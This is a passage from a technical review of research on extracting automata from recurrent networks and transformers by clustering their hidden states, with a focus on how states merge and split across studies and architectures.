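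How much splitting one finds depends on the threshold. In a smaller set of trials with the random-walk network, Vafa and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A very low threshold accepts almost anything, so states look merged, while a high one makes them look split. The number of clusters in k-means has a similar effect. The network fails at least one of the two tests at each of the four thresholds, but at 0.0001 it comes much closer to passing both than its main score of 0.50 suggests.

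Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, in effect extracting its transitions from outputs alone. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds a false street only where a route would otherwise be impossible. The resulting map contains streets that point in impossible directions. As a control, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate and reconstructed a map from those. This map was much closer to the real one, so random errors in following a correct map don't explain the network's mistakes.

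With random detours at 10% of the steps, nearly all of this network's routes remained valid, compared with 8% of those from the network trained on shortest routes. This comparison does not show that splitting is less harmful than merging, because the shortest-route network also has the worse compression score.

The tests need no activations, so they also work on language models that researchers can only prompt. Vafa and colleagues gave such models puzzles about how three people are seated, where the state is the set of arrangements the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21, meaning that it usually judged some further statement differently after two sets of clues with the same implications. Its distinction recall was 0.56.

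### Neurons assigned to states

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* measures the two errors in individual neurons. Its main example is a GPT-2-style transformer that tracks a running product in a group of 60 elements and writes out each intermediate state. At every step, the network combines one input element with the state it has just written. There are 3,600 such pairs, and 60 of them lead to each state.

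To assign a neuron to a state, the researchers multiply the neuron's activation on each pair by how much the neuron raises the output score of the state to which the pair leads. They then compare the neuron's 60 highest-scoring pairs with the 60 pairs that belong to each state. They assign the neuron to a state if the F1 score of this match is at least 0.2, whereas a random choice of pairs would score about 0.017. This procedure assigned a state to 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP block, and 15.5% matched a state perfectly.

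When the network computed a state, 79.7% of its most active neurons were assigned to that state (precision), but these made up only 25.3% of all the neurons assigned to it (recall). The researchers infer that the network uses different neurons for the same state at different steps. They found that, within a single step, pairs leading to the same state activate nearly the same neurons, and pairs leading to different states activate nearly separate sets.

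The recall figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Precision and recall have the same numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives the approximate size of the active set as a share of the neurons assigned to the state, which is 0.253/0.797, or about 32%. With an active set that small, recall could not have been much higher than 0.32 even with perfect precision. It would be low even if the same third of the neurons were active at every step. Comparing the neurons active for one state at two different steps would show whether they are the same.

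If the inference is right, clustering neuron activations would split single states across several clusters. Suppose a state activates 15 neurons at step 3 and 15 others at step 7, all with strength 1. The squared distance between the two activation vectors is 30, the same as between two different states that share no neurons. There would then be no basis in distance for k-means to group the two vectors, and it might produce a separate cluster for every combination of state and step. Minimisation does not repair this kind of split.

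All 30 neurons raise the output score of the same state, so the vectors they add to the residual stream should point in at least partly similar directions. Two prefixes could therefore lie far apart in the MLP block's neuron activations but close together in the residual stream just after the block, so whether one sees a split can depend on which of the two one clusters.

### Networks that track only a coset

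In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found a very regular kind of merging. They too trained networks to track a running product in a group, but without written intermediate states. The networks were trained to predict the state, so merging states lowers their accuracy.

The permutation task with three objects and six states shows what a coset is. Choose a subgroup H, meaning a set of rearrangements that contains every combination and every inverse of its members. One subgroup consists of doing nothing and swapping objects 1 and 2. The right coset of a state q is

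Hq = {hq : h ∈ H},

where hq means first h, then q. Each coset here contains two states, which agree on the place of object 3 and differ only in where objects 1 and 2 are. A network that tracks only the coset knows where object 3 is and merges the two states in each pair. If H instead consists of the three rotations, there are two cosets of three states each, and the coset records only whether the permutation is even or odd.

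A network can update either kind of coset one symbol at a time, but combining the cosets of two blocks of symbols is harder. Suppose the first block moves object 3 to place 1. Its final place then depends on where the second block moves the object in place 1. The second block's coset gives only the destination of the object in place 3, so the two cosets don't determine where object 3 ends up. Even and odd can always be combined, because two odd blocks make an even one. Subgroups whose cosets can always be combined in this way are called normal.

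In Zhang and Li's main experiments, four-layer transformers received symbols drawn uniformly from the whole group. They tracked the exact state over a short initial stretch, then generally kept only its coset of the commutator subgroup. For prefixes of three or more symbols, the symbol counts without their order always determine this coset, but don't always narrow the state down further. The next table gives accuracy at positions 17 to 100 and the accuracy of guessing at random within the correct coset.

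| Group | States | States per coset | Guessing within the coset | Exact state correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 8 | 8 | 1 | 100% | 98–99% |
| Permutations of 3 objects | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Even permutations of 4 objects | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Permutations of 4 objects | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Even permutations of 5 objects | 60 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In one network for the even permutations of four objects, the predicted state was in the right coset 99.96% of the time, and the network spread its probability almost evenly over that coset's four states. With the even permutations of five objects, all 60 states share a coset, so the network predicts the state no better than chance. In other runs, shuffling the symbols of a prefix beyond the initial stretch hardly changed the predictions of 28 networks, which supports the explanation that these networks ignore order.

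Zhang and Li also tested for merging without choosing a subgroup in advance. For each true state, they averaged the network's output probabilities over many prefixes, then grouped states whose averages were nearly the same. Of 41 saved transformers from nine groups, 38 merged exactly the states that share a commutator coset, and the other three kept all states separate. This test cannot detect splitting, because averaging over a state's prefixes hides any differences among them.

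These merges would be hard to spot in an extracted automaton. Merging q₀, q₁ and q₂ in the language without 000 produces determinism violations. But if each cluster contains one complete coset, every symbol sends the whole cluster to a single cluster, so the result is a valid automaton with no violations and too few states. The problem shows up only in the labels, because a single label per cluster would be wrong for most of its states.

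The merging also depends on prefix length. Even after five million updates, one network trained on the permutations of four objects tracked the exact state only through the first nine symbols. The same two states can therefore be distinct after short prefixes and merged after long ones.

Some transformers also distinguish states within this coset. With a different training setup and only odd permutations as input, one network for four objects tracked cosets of four states instead of 12, though less accurately as the prefix grew. For the eight symmetries of a square, networks trained only on a quarter-turn and one reflection learned to track the exact state almost perfectly. The training symbols therefore affect which states merge, even when the automaton's states stay the same.

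Recurrent networks of similar size often reached exact tracking, but merged states before they did. For the even permutations of five objects, Zhang and Li describe six recurrent networks that all passed through a stage with 20 cosets of three states each. Each coset corresponds to one placement of two of the five objects. The subgroup that defines these cosets is not normal, and the survey of standard transformers found no cosets of this kind. This contrast is consistent with recurrent networks updating a state symbol by symbol and transformers combining blocks of symbols, but it does not prove that the transformers combine blocks.

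There is also evidence that these recurrent networks represent the coset as an internal state. Zhang and Li averaged the vectors of each coset and found three directions that distinguish the averages in four of the networks, and seven in the other two. They then replaced a vector's components in these directions with those from another sequence. Over the next 50 symbols, the predictions followed the other sequence's coset 90.0–99.9% of the time. In the networks with three directions, the 20 averages lie almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron.

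### When outputs and clusters disagree

A network can encode a distinction that its outputs do not use. Vafa and colleagues fitted linear probes to the last layer of their street-map networks. For the network trained on shortest routes, the probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network's distinction recall was only 0.20. Its last-layer vectors evidently separate most intersections, but its predictions do not reliably reflect the differences. A study based on the vectors would therefore rate the network's map more highly than one based on its outputs.

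The reverse can also happen, because prefixes can behave consistently without forming compact clusters. Zhang and Li's transformers use vectors of 256 numbers, and the output for a group of 12 elements has 12 scores. A linear map from 256 numbers to 12 ignores at least 244 independent directions. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, prefixes of one state could scatter widely in those directions without changing the current prediction. k-means would split the state, but its prefixes would still pass the compression test as long as later predictions also agreed.

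Because a transformer's later predictions also draw on earlier positions, two prefixes may even share a cluster and still receive different continuations. It would therefore help to run both methods on the same pairs of prefixes:

| | Same continuations | Different continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | The network treats the prefixes as one state | The difference lies in other vectors, or is too small for the clustering |
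| Different clusters | The split does not affect the continuations tested | The network treats the prefixes as different states |

For the coset networks, the evidence from vectors and outputs mostly agrees. In the last layer, Zhang and Li's linear probe identified the coset more than 99.9% of the time. A probe for the exact state within the coset scored 24.85% for the even permutations of four objects, where chance is 25%. In a group with 24 states and three cosets, the spread within a coset was 0.0024 times the distance between cosets. If that spread includes individual vectors, not just the average for each state, k-means would almost certainly find three clusters of eight states each.

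Even so, the network may represent a distinction in a form that a linear probe misses, as with the counts of 1s on Parity. Zhang and Li found a learned feature that a linear probe read with only 51.1% accuracy, near chance, because the network represented it as the product of two other features. If each of the two is either +1 or −1, their four combinations form the corners of a square, and the product is the same at opposite corners. With k = 4, k-means could recover the product by putting each corner in its own cluster.

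## The same method on recurrent networks

Researchers designed the clustering procedure for recurrent networks, so results on these networks show which errors appear even when the method suits the architecture.

### The clustering hypothesis

A recurrent network that has learned its language perfectly must give different vectors to prefixes in different states. Clustering also requires similar vectors for prefixes in the same state, which perfect learning doesn't guarantee. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that in a well-trained recurrent network, the vectors already lie in distinct regions that correspond to the states of some DFA. Muškardin and colleagues call this the clustering hypothesis.

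In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues cut the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals and treated every resulting cell as a possible state, rather than looking for natural groups. With a single cut at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls into the cell (1, 0, 0). The number of cells then doubles with each added unit, so 20 units give more than a million. The cuts may also split a tight group of vectors near 0.5 across several cells. Later researchers turned to k-means and other methods that fit their regions to the data.

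Kolen objected in the same decade that the approach might be unsound. In a recurrent network, a tiny difference between two vectors can grow exponentially as the network reads more symbols. Two vectors in the same region may then move to different regions on the same input, which makes the extracted machine look non-deterministic even though the network is deterministic. According to Muškardin and colleagues, Zeng and Smyth found that clusters became less stable when the vectors came from longer strings, and proposed changing the training to prevent this.

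### Repeated extractions on the Tomita languages

Wang and colleagues tested how reliably the procedure works on the seven Tomita languages. Their networks use a separate weight matrix for each symbol, so that

hₜ = g(W_a hₜ₋₁),

where a is the symbol just read and g squashes every coordinate into the range from 0 to 1. This resembles a DFA, which also has one map from states to states for each symbol. For each language they trained ten networks with random starting vectors and ran k-means on each with every k from 3 to 15, which makes 130 extractions. An extraction counted as a success if the DFA classified all test strings of 3 to 15 symbols correctly.

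The success rate was 100% on Tomita 1, 50% on Tomita 3 and 75% on average. The choice of k accounts for much of the shortfall. Tomita 3 needs five states, so k = 3 and k = 4 could not succeed. On every language except Tomita 1 and 2, accuracy was low and erratic for k below 8 and much better above that. Networks with more hidden units also gave the correct DFA over a wider range of k.

Extraction sometimes succeeded before the network had finished learning. After ten epochs on Tomita 3, a network classified 99% of the short test strings correctly but only 9% of strings with 200 symbols, yet the DFA extracted from it made no errors. On Tomita 5, the DFA's accuracy stayed at 67% until the network stopped making mistakes, after about 800 epochs. This may be because the latest symbols give no information about the state in Tomita 5, so the clustering by recent symbols found even in untrained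 recurrent networks doesn't help.

Wang and colleagues treat their results as an answer to Kolen because extraction worked from many random starting vectors. But each of those networks was trained with its own starting vector, whereas Kolen's concern is about two nearby vectors inside one trained network. Testing that concern requires disturbing a vector and observing what the network does next.

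Merrill and Tsilivis compared k-means with their own method, state merging, on tanh networks with 100 units. With 300 strings, both methods found the correct automaton for Tomita 1 to 6 in each of five samples. On Tomita 7, k-means collapsed to one state, while state merging averaged 99.62% accuracy and was exactly right in three of five samples. State merging never joins two prefixes with different labels, whereas k-means ignores the labels, so the comparison isn't purely between clustering methods.

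The similarity threshold has a theoretical basis. As the weights of a tanh network grow, each coordinate of its hidden state approaches +1 or −1. With 100 coordinates, two different vectors of +1s and −1s are at least 0.2 apart after scaling to length 1. The default κ = 0.01 joins only vectors less than 0.14 apart, so in a fully saturated network it joins only identical vectors.

They also found that training continues to improve the clusters after accuracy stops rising. A network trained on Tomita 6 was perfect on its development set after two epochs, but extracting the correct DFA took far fewer strings after 20 epochs. On Tomita 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation tended to fall with further training, despite occasional jumps. So the amount of splitting depends partly on when training stops, and may differ a good deal between two equally accurate networks.

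### Hundreds of languages

The Tomita languages are few and small. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) generated about 500 random regular languages with minimal DFAs of up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language, and fitted readouts from the hidden vectors to the DFA states. Nonlinear readouts did no better than linear ones. Accuracy for single states was not very high, and it fell as the DFAs got larger.

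Groups of states were easier to recover. Michalenko and colleagues repeatedly merged the two states whose merger most raised the readout's accuracy, until only two groups were left. Having fewer classes raises accuracy whichever states are merged, so they also merged states at random for comparison. The chosen merges gave higher accuracy than the random ones, and a few were generally enough to reach 90%.

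The merges often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the readout confused two states that both read a run of the letters a to d, in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, it tended to confuse states that occur at the same position in the string.

These are nevertheless different states of a minimal DFA, so a recurrent network that had fully learned its language would represent them with distinct vectors. The readouts may have missed the difference, but even an oversized nonlinear readout never reproduced all of its training labels. This suggests that the vectors overlap because the networks had not fully learned their languages, which was possible because they only had to reach a threshold accuracy.

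Muškardin and colleagues set a stricter standard. They trained networks on 59 languages with up to 12 states, using 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols and aiming for perfect validation accuracy over three consecutive epochs. They kept the 1,350 of 1,416 networks that scored at least 80% on a further test. These included simple recurrent networks with tanh or ReLU units and two gated types, LSTMs and GRUs.

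Logistic regression, a linear readout, separated all the states perfectly in 91% of these networks. With k set to eight times the number of states, k-means produced clusters that never mixed states in 58%. Its mean ambiguity was only 0.018, but the worst network scored 0.67. This k gives at most 96 clusters for roughly 10,000 vectors, so the good scores are not trivial. The gap between 91% and 58% shows how often states are linearly separable without forming groups that k-means can find.

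Single states were much easier to read here than in the networks of Michalenko and colleagues, probably because the training sets were larger and the stopping rule was stricter. Muškardin and colleagues also followed one simple recurrent network, one LSTM and one GRU through training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. If a network stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, its ambiguity stayed constant.

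GRUs were the easiest networks to cluster and ReLU networks the hardest. Muškardin and colleagues suggest this is because ReLU activations have no upper limit, whereas tanh units can settle near their extreme values.

*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024), the published version of this work, adds context-free languages, a larger class that includes brackets nested to any depth. Clustering was substantially less accurate on these. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because no finite set of clusters can be fully correct for a language that needs infinitely many states.

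### Training with noise

One can also train a network so that compact clusters form. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, add random noise inside the tanh function:

hₜ = tanh(W_x xₜ + W_h hₜ₋₁ + hₜ₋₁ ∘ ξₜ + b).

Here xₜ encodes the symbol, ξₜ is a vector of random numbers, and ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The tanh curve is steep near zero and almost flat at its ends, so a unit's output stays steady under noise only if it is close to +1 or −1. Because the noise is multiplied by the unit's previous activation, a unit at zero receives none. A penalty on large weights can therefore switch off units the network doesn't need.

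In a network with 20 units trained on Tomita 3, only four units stayed active. They could form 16 patterns of +1 and −1, of which eight occurred. These eight patterns served as the clusters, so there was no need to choose k. From each cluster, every symbol led to exactly one cluster. Minimisation reduced the eight clusters to the correct five states, so even in this tidy network some states were split across clusters.

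Oliva and Lago-Fernández also tested Kolen's objection. They placed the network in a cluster, shifted its vector at random and let it read more symbols. Within a few steps the vectors returned to the centres of the expected clusters, so small differences shrank instead of growing. They also had 20 networks per language read strings of a million symbols, about 10,000 times the training length, and the networks did not lose accuracy. An ordinary LSTM began to fail on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 symbols. These results answer Kolen's objection for networks trained with noise. Without noise, a typical unit's activation varied over the whole range from −1 to +1, so ordinary networks may be less stable.

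### How merged vectors become transitions

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* proposes an explanation for why training would move equivalent prefixes together even when the outputs are already right. The explanation is based on streaming parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd, for strings of any length. The researchers trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on all strings of up to ten symbols, and its error also fell to zero on test strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

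At each epoch they extracted an automaton by treating vectors within a very small distance of each other as one state. The automaton had few states at first because small random weights put all the vectors close together. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string. States began to merge around the time the training error reached zero, and once the automaton had become finite, the error dropped simultaneously for strings of all lengths.

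Merging has this effect because a recurrent network computes each state from only the previous state and the next symbol. If the vectors for 11 and 1111 become identical, so do the vectors for 111 and 11111, and for any longer strings formed by adding the same symbols to both. That branch of the tree then loops back to an earlier state. When every branch ends in such a loop, the network can process strings of any length using only the states it already has.

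To explain the merging itself, the researchers model two nearby vectors and the outputs that follow them after N shared continuations. They let gradient descent change the vectors and the outputs freely. The squared distance between the vectors then settles at

d² = ½A + √(¼A² + B²),

with

A = d₀² − c · (mean squared difference between the initial outputs) / d₀²,

B² = c · (mean squared difference between the correct outputs).

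Here d₀ is the initial distance, and c is proportional to N. If the correct outputs agree after every continuation, B is zero. The formula then gives d² = A if A is positive and zero otherwise, so two equivalent prefixes merge completely when A is negative. Many continuations or a small initial distance make merging more likely. If the correct outputs differ after even one continuation, B is positive and the vectors stay apart. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of prefixes merged, and in every pair the two prefixes agreed on all future outputs.

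The formula also suggests which states k-means is most likely to confuse. In membership prediction for the language without 000, four of the 31 continuations of up to four symbols give q₀ and q₁ different labels, while 27 give q₀ and the garbage state different labels. B is therefore about 0.38 times as large for the first pair as for the second. If A is the same for both pairs, q₀ and q₁ end up closer together than q₀ and the garbage state, although they never merge. This is only a rough guide because the model assumes that the vectors start out close, but the prediction would fit the confusions between similar states that Michalenko and colleagues found.

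But equivalent prefixes don't always merge. With small initial weights, each update shrinks the differences between vectors, so long prefixes start closer together than short ones and merge more easily. Short prefixes often keep their own states, and some pairs never come close enough to interact. The strings of up to ten symbols form about a million pairs with equal parity, so if the count of merged pairs covers all of them, only about a tenth merged. The final automaton had far more than two states, and minimisation reduced it to the correct two. A recurrent network can therefore generalise perfectly while keeping many redundant states.

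The mean distance between the vectors rose throughout training, so the merging was not a side effect of them all shrinking towards one point. The researchers saw similar behaviour with tanh units and on random automata with up to seven states.

### The negative result for a transformer

In a transformer, merged vectors don't necessarily lead to loops, because the next vector also depends on earlier positions. Gradient descent might still move vectors that should produce the same output closer together, and the researchers looked for this in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96.

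States merged in the attention matrix but not clearly among the hidden vectors, and the same was true for modular addition. The value vectors, which attention averages, showed a weaker form of merging, and the key vectors, which determine where attention goes, showed none.

This is weak evidence about regular languages. Each input is a single subtraction problem of fixed length, so prefixes can't keep getting longer and merging states can't create loops. The number of states also depends heavily on the distance threshold below which two vectors count as one state. The researchers set it at 1.25 times the largest initial distance, and a much larger or smaller value gave either one state or the maximum number at every epoch. A fixed threshold may also miss merging if all the vectors spread out during training, because the vectors for equivalent inputs can become close relative to the others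 while the distance between them stays above the threshold.

### Transducers for real words

Current work uses the old procedure to build practical tools. Ginn and colleagues extract finite-state transducers, automata that also write output at each transition. One of their tasks is inflecting words, such as turning "run" with tags for the third person singular into "runs". They align the input and output letters, train a simple recurrent network to predict the output for each next input symbol, and cluster its vectors with k-means.

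During training they penalise the spectral norm of the weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Keeping the norm small limits how fast differences between vectors can grow, which was Kolen's concern. They found that the penalty made extraction more robust. They avoid gated networks because the memory cells keep information about earlier states, although GRUs were the easiest networks to cluster in Muškardin and colleagues' experiments.

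The algorithm starts at the initial state and splits clusters whose transitions conflict in destination or output. A split may leave an earlier cluster leading to two places, so the algorithm puts the earlier clusters back in the queue and checks them again. It then drops transitions with too few votes and minimises the result. In a recurrent network, splitting can in principle resolve these conflicts, because two vectors that lead to different places on the same symbol cannot be identical. Vectors from a single transformer layer may be identical and still lead to different places.

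For nine of the 22 languages, the extracted transducers came within five percentage points of the accuracy of ones written by human experts. For Cebuano, both reached 86.5% accuracy, but the extracted transducer had 280 states and the expert's had 30. Minimisation had already removed equivalent states, so the remaining ones behave differently on at least some strings. For Tagalog, the extracted transducer reached 38% and the expert's 78%.

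Predicting pronunciation from spelling went worse, with accuracies between 6% and 60%. The sound of the c in "cat" and "cent" depends on the next letter, which a network reading from left to right has not yet received, so better clusters would not solve this problem.

Ginn and colleagues also trained networks to tell correct from incorrect pairs of strings, or to predict the next aligned pair of symbols. No training task was clearly best across the four datasets. One would expect this if a recurrent network has to keep its states distinct whatever its outputs are, but the experiment measured how accurate the transducers were, not how much states were mixed.

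### Separating architecture from everything else

No published study appears to have clustered the vectors of transformers and recurrent networks trained on the same regular languages under the same conditions. Comparing separate studies is risky because they differ in much more than architecture.

| Study | Network | Training labels | Longest training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Recurrent, one matrix per symbol | Membership | 15 symbols |
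| Merrill and Tsilivis | Recurrent, tanh | Membership of every prefix | 100 symbols |
| Muškardin and colleagues | Recurrent, four types | Membership or Moore machine output | 15 symbols |
| *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* | Recurrent, ReLU | Parity | 10 symbols |
| Adriaensen and Maene | One-layer transformer | States or valid next symbols | 32 symbols |

Differences in training labels alone could make the two architectures look misleadingly different. Adriaensen and Maene's transformers separated states that mostly had different labels, whereas the recurrent networks separated many states with the same label. Equally clean clusters would therefore be weaker evidence of automaton states in the transformer. The two architectures should differ most on membership prediction, where the most states share a label.

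String length matters too, because most of the recurrent clusters come from strings of 15 symbols or fewer, and a transformer might also look good in that range. A test limited to short strings could miss the kind of merging that Zhang and Li found, which began only after a short initial stretch. Recurrent networks can also fail on long strings, as Wang and colleagues' networks did at 200 symbols.

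The choice of vector also affects the comparison. States that merge in a transformer's last layer may still be distinct in other layers, whereas a recurrent network has nowhere else to store the difference. Clustering all layers together would be fairer. Perhaps the recurrent network should also use ReLU units, because tanh and gated units have bounded activations that can saturate and form compact clusters for reasons unrelated to recurrence. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are not bounded in this way.

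Splitting also occurs in recurrent networks that have learned their language perfectly, including those trained with noise, so a transformer's split states need not result from its lack of a recurrent state.

Zhang and Li come closest to a matched comparison of how recurrent networks and transformers merge states, though they used outputs and probes instead of clustering. With the same groups and state labels, recurrent networks often tracked the state exactly in cases where transformers of similar size tracked only a coset. Since the training task was the same, the difference probably comes from architecture, which affects what each network can easily learn.

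By contrast, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) found that probes could detect whether two positions were in the same automaton state more easily in transformers than in the other architectures they tested. They gave every architecture the same in-context task, which was to infer an unfamiliar automaton from example strings in the prompt. This task may favour transformers because they can look back at earlier examples directly, while a recurrent network has to compress both the examples and the current state into one vector. A trained probe can also separate states that do not form compact clusters, so k-means might rank the architectures differently.
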